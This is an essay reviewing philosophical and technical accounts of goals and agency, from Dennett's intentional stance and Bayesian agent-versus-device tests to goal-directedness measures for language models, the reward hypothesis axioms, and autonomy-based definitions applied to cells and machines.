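The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is worth describing something in terms of goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics and facts about what the system is made of. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its designer intended. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and working out what such an agent would do. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow the voltages in its chips and has probably never read its code, but can predict fairly reliably that it will move its queen out of danger.

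On this view, a goal has to help with prediction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives several examples, some of them Dennett's. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heater on below 20" and "it keeps the room near 20" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is at the other extreme. It can play well without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of an enormous list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

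Dennett thought that goals are more than convenient fictions, because the patterns the intentional stance picks out are objective. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a real pattern if there is a way to describe them more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He also imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. If they watched someone order shares by telephone, they could predict every movement of the person's fingers and vocal cords, but they would miss that countless physically different movements would have placed the same order. That was true before anyone adopted the intentional stance. How well we can predict something when we choose to treat it as an agent is not up to us.

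In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) instead conclude from Dennett's account that anyone who relies on the intentional stance must give up on measuring goals objectively, because several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Dennett accepted that rival interpretations could do equally well. But a street map and a railway map of one city can both be accurate, and both must still put the central station in the right place. Having several good interpretations means only that there may be no fact about which of them gives the system's real goal, as perhaps with "exactly 20 degrees" and "roughly 20 degrees".

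### Whether the inside matters

Realists about goals hold that a system has a goal only if it has the right internal states and those states cause its behaviour, so they object that successful prediction is not enough to show that it has one. Suppose a child steers a toy mouse towards some cheese by remote control. Assuming that the toy wants the cheese lets us predict its path very well, but if anyone wants the toy to get there, it is the child. A defender of Dennett can answer that this prediction fails as soon as the child puts the controller down, and that a better prediction covers the child and the toy together.

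This answer is harder to give about a program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored list of moves, one for every position. We can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, and nobody is steering it. But nothing in the program represents winning, and a realist would say that only the person who wrote the list had a goal. A defender of Dennett can reply that such lists are possible only for very simple games. A list for chess would be far too long to store, so any program that plays chess well has to do something closer to working out its moves. This reply makes the disagreement less important in practice, but it doesn't show that the realist is wrong about noughts and crosses.

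Realists also have to say which internal states count as having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that systems with very different insides could all seek cheese, so a sign of the goal in one may not exist in another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may in fact be looking for cheese, even though nothing inside it represents cheese as such. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

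Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks don't encode goals directly, but the classifiers could also have failed because they were the wrong tool. Both kinds they tried used raw weights, and researchers have had more success with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

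### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, and compares two kinds of explanation. If the system is a "device", some rule leads from its inputs and past outputs to its next output. If it is an "agent", it has some goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives

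P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

M_g is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same probability averaged over all the device rules. One natural choice is to give shorter descriptions more weight in both averages. If the goal description is k bits shorter than the best device rule, and both fit perfectly, the probability of "agent" is roughly 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ). For the thermostat, k is about 0, so the probability is about a half. If k is 10, the probability is 0.999.

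The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

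| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
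| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The observer's prior opinion makes little difference to some of these results. The odds that the circling triangle is a device are nearly 300 million to 1, so even someone who began by thinking agents a thousand times more likely would still conclude that it is a device. The list of hypotheses matters much more. The triangle that changes course looks like a device until the observer allows for agents that change their minds, and then it looks overwhelmingly like an agent. The result for the circling triangle might also have been different if running in circles had been one of the possible goals. The method has no "neither" option, so it gives random movement a 92% chance of being a device even though both explanations are poor.

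Extending the method to every possible program creates a further difficulty. A program can contain a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device made up of the planner and its goal. The planner adds only a fixed number of bits, which limits how strongly even a very long record can favour the agent description. Penalising programs that take a long time to run avoids this limit. However, the penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a lower starting weight to compensate. They call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. A later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), covers attributing beliefs as well as goals.

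### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they ask how much a goal helps to predict behaviour compared with guessing at random. For a single decision D in situation S, with n options, their measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n) ]

E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β is the behaviour predicted from the goal, with each option's probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). A large β describes a system that nearly always picks the best option, and β = 0 describes one that chooses at random. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

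Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese matches these probabilities, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could count scores for avoidance as negative, which would separate seeking from avoiding. It wouldn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a mouse that hates cheese but always chooses badly would still get the same score as one that loves it.

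The measure was tested on a windy grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Scores fell as the agent's policy became more random. They also fell when the goal region grew from one square to four, because more policies could reach the larger region, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

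If we agree that a rock has no options, then n = 1, there is nothing to predict, and this measure correctly gives the rock a score of 0. But if a modeller lists "roll" and "stay" as the rock's options and gives it a utility for reaching the bottom of the hill, it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on which variables one chooses. Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they think there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They suggest that changing the environment, as in the causal definition of agents, might separate real goals from spurious ones. The rock would presumably fail that test, because it would roll down the hill whatever was at the bottom.

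The measure also can't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A mouse that walks to a square to get the cheese on it may therefore seem to want to reach the square just as much. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a broader version of this problem, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein, or to stop being hungry. One can design experiments to separate any two of these descriptions, but not all the possible descriptions at once. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when two mice compete for the cheese and each has to predict what the other will do.

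### Goals in language models

A system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

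In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.5, then its goal-directedness (GD) is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

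The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

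Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly. If so, a model that stops measuring early would get the same score whether it was pursuing a tall tower half-heartedly or was fully committed to both a tall tower and a short answer.

Arghal and colleagues therefore examined a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes, and trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the grid from its activations. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They identified walls poorly, but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on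 the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often moving towards its goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of these matches must be due to chance, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves were also optimal slightly more often on the real grid than on the reconstructed one, at about 87%.

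Goals are hard to separate from mistakes. For example, when Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. One could say that getting the key was a weak goal of the model, or that its only goal was to reach the goal square and it wrongly treated the key as useful.

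Probes show only that information is present in a model, which may not be using it, so they may not settle such questions as a realist might hope. Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to see whether the model's moves would change. This worked only when they altered every layer at once, so they leave open whether the internal map causes the behaviour. They also chose what the probes should look for. A probe that can find the goal square doesn't show that reaching the square is the model's goal, because a model whose goal was to please its user would also need information about where the square was.

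### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that the need for choices like these isn't peculiar to goals. They divide agency into four conditions, based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that nobody can apply any of them without first making a commitment of some kind:

- Individuality requires a boundary between the system and its environment.
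- Being the source of one's actions requires a set of causal variables. It seems clear that a bird flaps its own wings and that a wall doesn't knock itself down when a wrecking ball hits it. But the causal test for agents can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- Normativity, or having goals, requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. It might be usefulness in prediction, simplicity or maximum entropy (assuming as little as possible beyond what the goal implies).
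- Adaptivity requires a decision about which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy does different things in different states, but always does the same thing in the same state, so one can call it adaptive or not.

They call this set of four commitments a reference frame. Since a system is an agent only if it meets the other conditions within some boundary, they conclude that agency itself depends on the frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

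Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that every verdict about agency changes with the frame. The claim about causal variables is only that different choices of variables give different answers in some cases. Perhaps a pebble fails at least one condition in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. If so, "a pebble is not an agent" would be as secure as most things we know. The argument better supports the weaker conclusion that one has to adopt some frame to ask whether something is an agent.

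Abel and colleagues also say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the need to choose one. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so one has to name a liquid before asking whether salt is soluble. Once the liquid is named, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Much of what Abel and colleagues say about adaptivity is similar. They quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and what matters is what that something is. The thermostat adapts to the temperature but not to having its heater reversed, and both facts hold in everyone's frame.

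The term "reference frame" also suggests a comparison with physics. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but an exact rule converts one into the other, and observers in both frames agree on whether she will bump into the man in front of her. Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, and don't say what, if anything, stays the same in all frames. Without these, it is hard to tell whether two people who disagree about a thermostat's agency are describing the same facts differently or one of them is wrong.

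The claim of arbitrariness is strongest for goals, because several goals fit the thermostat's behaviour equally well. But many others fit it badly, and if Dennett is right, better predictions are a reason to prefer one description to another. Abel and colleagues could answer that valuing prediction is itself a choice. It is, but physicists make the same choice when they describe planetary orbits as ellipses rather than more complicated curves, and few people conclude that the shape of an orbit is arbitrary.

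### A criterion based on information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel and colleagues make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. This describes a consequence of the view and doesn't show that the view is false. However, they also propose an alternative, which depends on how a system processes information and not on what its behaviour looks like from outside. Writing x for the input, y for the output and ε for random error, they distinguish three classes:

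- Class I: y(t) = α(t)x(t) + ε(t). The system reacts immediately and has no memory. It may strengthen or weaken its input by a factor α, which can change over time but doesn't depend on the input.
- Class II: y(t) = F[x(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input in a way that can lose information and may depend on earlier inputs, but the transformation F is fixed.
- Class III: yₜ = Fₜ[xₜ] + εₜ, and Fₜ₊₁ = G(Fₜ, yₜ). The transformation itself changes, by a rule G, depending on what the system has done.

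Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They illustrate Class II with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. For Class III, they add two slowly changing quantities that adjust how strongly the memristor responds and the level around which it responds. When they simulated both with a regular wave as input, the plain memristor's graph of output against input kept retracing the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted. Anyone who measured the same inputs and outputs would see this difference.

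The classes may still depend on a frame. The adaptive memristor belongs to Class III because its two slow quantities count as part of the transformation. But they change according to fixed equations, just as the plain memristor's internal state does. If we count them as part of the state too, the transformation never changes and the device belongs to Class II. We can redescribe any Class III system this way by treating Fₜ as part of its state and G as its fixed rule. The same question came up with the thermostat that learned to use a reversed heater, since its policy changed only if its memory counted as part of the policy. Assigning slow changes to the rule and fast ones to the state would still require somebody to choose the cutoff between slow and fast.

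Thermostats are also hard to classify in this scheme. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" normally just means switching fully on or off. Apart from random error, one should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output. A heater that is on shows only that the room is below 20 degrees, so the simple thermostat in the earlier example seems to belong to Class II. The thermostat they simulated is in Class I because it switches at set times regardless of its input, which makes it more like a timer.

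Neither Class I nor Class II systems can be agents on this account, so it excludes the thermostat whichever of the two classes it belongs to. The line between Class II and Class III matters more because it determines whether a system could be an agent. Kagan and colleagues need someone to draw that line by choosing the inputs and outputs and saying what counts as a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues would call those choices a boundary and a standard of adaptivity, two of the four parts of a frame.

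## What a goal can be and whose goal it is

Some goals may not be expressible as reward functions. Someone may want a varied diet, a criminal sentence that is both just and merciful, or a retirement without nasty surprises, and none of these goals is stated in numbers. A reward function also doesn't show whose goal it represents. A robot can get a perfect score for delivering parcels even if only its owners and their customers want the parcels delivered.

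### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of the rewards, each a single number, that an agent receives over time. The field's reliance on this idea is the third dogma that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain why the hypothesis matters by combining it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

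Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, but work out exactly what a goal must be like for it to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories of observations and actions, and of lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it leads to always ranks at least as high. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same way. Their theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action. A Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the ranking meets five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

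- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, there are some odds at which a lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
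- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Although a ranking has no numbers in it, lotteries let us define the differences in value that the last axiom mentions. A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D if an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. When γ is 1, the axiom implies that someone facing an even chance of a good or a bad evening doesn't mind which of them would start with a ten-minute wait.

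The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, such that a lottery is better if its average utility is higher. The fifth makes it possible to build up that utility one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is the discount factor. An empty history has utility 0. The discount factor can vary from step to step, whereas the usual formalism fixes it.

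Suppose a man eats either fish or meat each day and wants variety. He prefers fish then meat to fish then fish, and meat then fish to meat then meat. By the formula, the first preference means that

r(fish) + γ(fish)r(meat) > r(fish) + γ(fish)r(fish)

so r(meat) must be greater than r(fish). By the same reasoning, the second preference means that r(fish) must be greater than r(meat). No reward that depends only on the day's meal can satisfy both. But if his observations each day include what he ate the day before, a reward of 1 for eating something different expresses his goal perfectly. Bowling and colleagues point out that with the first four axioms alone, one can always define a reward as the change in utility that each new step brings. The difficulty is that this reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom therefore limits how much of the past the reward can depend on, and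 a modeller can often get round it by putting more of the past into the state.

Goals about what kind of person to be are harder to accommodate. Someone may want to be incorruptible, so that she would refuse a bribe if offered one. If nobody ever offers one, the policy of refusing bribes and the policy of taking them lead to the same history, and Bowling and colleagues assume that policies with the same histories are equally good. They use this assumption to set aside a 2021 example in which the only acceptable policy does the right thing in a state it never reaches. They could add that the histories can differ if there is any chance of a bribe. Even so, their theorem is about goals for what happens, and wanting to be a certain kind of person seems to involve more than that.

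In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward functions with sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of letters means nothing outside a language. If we multiply all the thermostat's rewards by ten, the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the goal is the same. On this view, the content of a goal is a ranking of policies, and a reward function is one way of writing it down. This also explains why a goal is not just the behaviour it leads to. In one of their examples, a rat could have the goal of getting a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on one side of the route, or the goal of getting the same big piece and a small pink piece on the other side. Averaging the best paths for these two goals might take the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and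 then plan a path.

### Incomparable values and risk

An agent can have several aims without breaking any of the axioms. A self-driving taxi can balance safety, punctuality and energy use with a single reward if there is a fixed rate at which it should trade one for another. But there may be no such rate. Bowling and colleagues note that being indifferent between two things is different from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared.

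Suppose a judge is torn between the full sentence that justice seems to require and a shorter, merciful one. She would probably still be torn after learning that the shorter sentence would save the court ten pounds, whereas if she were indifferent, any small advantage should be enough to decide her choice. A single utility can't represent this, because if both sentences have a utility of 5 and the saving is worth anything, the shorter one now has more than 5. Two reward functions could represent it, one for justice and one for mercy, with a sentence counting as better only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other.

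However, when two reward functions conflict, they don't determine which sentence the judge should pass, and she still has to pass one. A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that her choice shows how much weight she gives to each virtue. But she could choose differently in an identical case next week without having changed her mind about either virtue, and a fixed weighting that favoured one sentence would then misdescribe her. Completeness is a substantial claim about values, and people who think some values are incomparable have good reason to reject it.

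Hamidi and Deacon argue that Completeness also fails for living things. Evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, each suited to its own way of life, and there is no fact about which is better. That seems true, but Completeness is about how one agent ranks the outcomes it could face, and no organism faces a choice between being grass and being a grasshopper. The example shows that there is no overall ranking of evolution's products, but it leaves open whether any particular organism's goals are incomplete.

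Ordinary caution about risk fits the axioms. If the value of money to someone grows with its square root, £50 for sure is worth about 7.1 to her and an even chance of £100 is worth 5, so she prefers the £50. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that dislikes variation itself and subtracts a penalty for variance from its average total. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of whatever came first gives exactly 1 every time. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the steady 1 is better. But a reward based only on the latest step can't make this policy the best one, because the right choice depends on what came first. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom, and including the first reward in the state solves it.

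More strangely, someone with this penalty would turn down a free ticket that pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, even though she can't lose anything by taking it, because the ticket has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. This violates Independence. She prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but mixing each with an equal chance of 0 gives the ticket and nothing, and she prefers nothing. In this case, the axiom seems more reasonable than the goal.

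Some researchers combine rewards in ways other than adding them up. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) takes no position on the reward hypothesis. It replaces the sum with other summaries, such as the lowest reward so far, that a program can update at each step from a record of fixed size. This requirement excludes the median and the semivariance, which measures variation on only one side of the average, usually the bad side.

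Goals with limits can also violate Independence. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while limiting its risk. Suppose it wants as much food as possible, but its average daily risk of death must not exceed 2%. It can feed in a meadow, feed in a ravine, or stay in its burrow, where there is no food and no risk.

| Plan | Average food | Average risk | Within the limit? |
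|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 4 | 1% | yes |
| Ravine | 10 | 3% | no |
| Meadow or burrow, with equal chances | 2 | 0.5% | yes |
| Ravine or burrow, with equal chances | 5 | 1.5% | yes |

The meadow is better than the ravine, but an even chance of the ravine or the burrow is better than an even chance of the meadow or the burrow. The best plan is to toss a coin between the meadow and the ravine, which gives an average of 7 units of food at exactly 2% risk. If we express this goal as a reward of food minus three times the risk in percentage points, the meadow, the ravine and the coin toss all score 1, even though going to the ravine every day breaks the risk limit. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both of the options it combines.

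Hamidi and Deacon think that organisms have goals like this because variables such as body temperature have lethal limits. But a lethal limit applies to what actually happens to an animal, which dies if it gets too hot, however cool it is on average. A reward function can handle this by assigning a very low reward to death. The violation of Independence depends on a limit on the average, so Hamidi and Deacon would need to show that an animal's own goals include such a limit.

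People also break these axioms in practice, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in their studies of how people choose. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a perfectly rational goal and pursue it badly. That is fair, but it means that their theorem applies to such people only if their goals satisfy the axioms even when their choices don't.

### A standard that belongs to the system

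The same five axioms of the theorem apply to two cases. In what Bowling and colleagues call the subjective case, the preferences belong to the agent that does the maximising. In the objective case, they belong to a designer, who sends the agent rewards and may observe things it can't. Covering both cases makes the theorem more general, but a reward function can therefore express a ranking perfectly without showing whether the ranking belongs to the agent or the designer.

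For Barandiaran and colleagues, the difference decides whether something is an agent. Their normativity condition requires a system to regulate its interaction with its environment according to a norm of its own, so that the interaction can succeed or fail. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents. A bacterium that swims away from food has failed at something even though it has broken no law of physics, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. An observer's standard is not enough. A gardener may think that a snail has behaved badly by eating the lettuces, but the snail has succeeded by its own standard.

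They illustrate their three conditions with five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve or follow its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
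| Bacterium swimming in response to its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An agent must both drive the interaction and follow a norm of its own. The cell and the kitten fail the first condition, and the person with the tremor fails the second. An agent must also be an individual, because otherwise there would be nothing for the norm to belong to.

Shivering is a harder case because it is as involuntary as a tremor but keeps the body warm, so it seems to meet all three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues might exclude it, since they say that an agent has to regulate itself as a whole and that a subsystem with a fixed norm of its own is really an outside constraint. But the bacterium also swims using a specialised subsystem, which its metabolism adjusts, and the body's general condition affects shivering too. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about reflexes.

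### The argument from self-maintenance

To explain how a bacterium could have a norm of its own, Barandiaran and colleagues appeal to the way living things keep themselves in existence:

1. An organism's parts keep breaking down, and it lasts only because its own activity replaces them.
2. That activity needs conditions, such as a supply of food, which the surroundings don't guarantee.
3. So some of what the organism does keeps it going, and some brings it closer to its end.
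4. The organism therefore has a standard by which its activity succeeds or fails, whatever any observer wants.

They call this dependence on constant activity precariousness. A rock is not precarious, since it lasts without doing anything. They quote Jonas, who says that "to be" is the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism.

Barandiaran restated the argument in 2025 with a simple model of a protocell, a hypothetical or laboratory-made forerunner of the living cell. It runs on three reactions:

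A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. Each time round the cycle, one molecule of A uses up one of F and becomes two of A, which keeps the process going. The cycle also produces M, which forms a membrane around the whole system. B has to turn into C and M fast enough to replace the membrane as it decays. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst and fast enough that the cycle doesn't run down. Each part can therefore do its job well or badly, judged by what the other parts need for the whole to last.

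Barandiaran contrasts the protocell with a tornado. A tornado also keeps its shape only while energy flows through it, and its overall pattern helps to hold it together. But when the weather changes, it can do nothing to keep itself going. A protocell can start to control some of the conditions it depends on, for example by changing what passes through its membrane. He therefore counts protocells as agents and tornadoes as something less than agents.

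The weakest step is the last one. A candle flame goes on burning only as long as it melts wax and draws in air, but it would be odd to say that a draught is bad for the flame in the way that poison is bad for a mouse. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the flame doesn't regulate its supply of wax or air. That is a good reason to deny that the flame acts, but it doesn't explain why lasting should count as success for a cell. Alternatively, they could say that a "norm" is a condition that a self-maintaining, self-regulating system must meet to continue. The conclusion then follows, but it establishes only that the cell has a standard to meet, not that anything matters to the cell.

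### The definition of 2009

Barandiaran and colleagues turn the argument into a definition. A system S is an agent, with respect to a particular coupling with an environment E, if and only if it meets two conditions, each of which has several parts:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - S is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down or stop without the network.
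   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself determines and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates the coupling adaptively.
   - S changes the constraints that determine how S and E affect each other.
   - The change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

These conditions don't mention actions, goals or agents, so the definition avoids the circularity they found in most AI definitions. The definition is also meant to yield the three earlier requirements. The network makes S an individual, the conditions the network depends on give it norms, and the adaptive modulation makes S the source of the interaction. The definition is relative to a coupling, so the same person can be an agent when she drinks a glass of water but not when her hand trembles.

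The processes don't have to be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive and having to regulate one's interactions is enough for agency but may not be necessary. Patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits could also form networks that maintain themselves. They admit they have yet to explain how a system could be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

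### The dispute over machines

On this account, most machines are not agents. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function that somebody else has fixed is not a model of agency. An agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does, in a way that matters for its continued activity. The thermostat does neither, because if the room gets too cold, it carries on exactly as before and only the people in the room are worse off. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Barandiaran adds that robots need people to design them and to keep them in existence.

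In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) applies the same three conditions and reaches the opposite verdict. He considers systems that follow rules written by programmers, systems that learn, and hybrids of the two. He counts them as individuals because their hardware or software sets them apart and because they are programmed to interact with an environment. They are the source of their interactions because they use computational resources to produce them. They meet the normativity condition "trivially", because they are programmed to reduce errors, maximise rewards or carry out some other function. He concludes that all of them are minimal agents, and takes this as a reason for a finer scale.

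But Longin's own description of the normativity condition requires norms that the system generates, and a programmed goal is not obviously one of those. He shows that AI systems have goals in the sense of the perception, action and goal model, but nobody in this dispute denies that. He also tests whether they are the source of their interactions by looking at energy and statistics, two approaches that Barandiaran and colleagues considered and rejected. His argument therefore works for looser versions of the three conditions. In 2021, Elena Popa tied the goals of machines to human ones, which suggests that we could describe the parcel robot as really pursuing a goal, but one it has because its owners do.

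### Goals from evolution and upbringing

One objection to excluding machines is that no organism starts with goals entirely of its own making. A bacterium's attraction to sugar evolved, and children learn from their parents to value honesty. If a goal that comes from outside a system can't belong to it, then bacteria and people have no goals of their own either.

Barandiaran and colleagues can accept that goals often come from outside. They say that an individual can adopt a norm from other people if it acts on the norm, succeeds or fails by it, and is affected by the result. For example, a child who has come to care about honesty feels worse about herself when she lies. The important question is then how failure affects the individual, not where the norm came from.

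This reply makes it harder to exclude every machine. Suppose the parcel robot drives to a charging point whenever its battery runs low. It can't move without charge, and it can't get charge without moving, so each process depends on the other and would run down without it. The robot also changes its route in a way that keeps both going. It seems to meet the 2009 definition, at least if moving and charging are enough to count as a network.

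Barandiaran would point out that people built the robot and have to repair it. But a kitten's mother also produced it and keeps it alive. A better reply is that the kitten's body constantly rebuilds itself, while charging doesn't replace the robot's worn wheels. The robot can also sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and work perfectly when someone charges it. But some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years before growing again, so being able to stop and restart doesn't exclude the robot.

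Even if the robot has a goal of its own, that goal is to stay charged. Delivering parcels is still the company's goal, unless deliveries help to keep the robot running. Similarly, bacteria that a drug company has engineered to produce insulin have their own norms, but producing insulin is not one of them. So a system can be an agent in this sense even though the goal that a modeller would write into its reward function is somebody else's.

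Hamidi and Deacon agree that an agent in reinforcement learning has norms that are "borrowed, not generated". Engineers sometimes add a reward for curiosity or for empowerment, but this only replaces one human-designed objective with another. Biologists can trace an animal's rewards to the levels of temperature, water and so on that its body has to maintain, and trace those levels to evolution. But evolution has no purposes, and it can't begin until there is something that survives and reproduces, so the existence of that first thing needs an explanation too.

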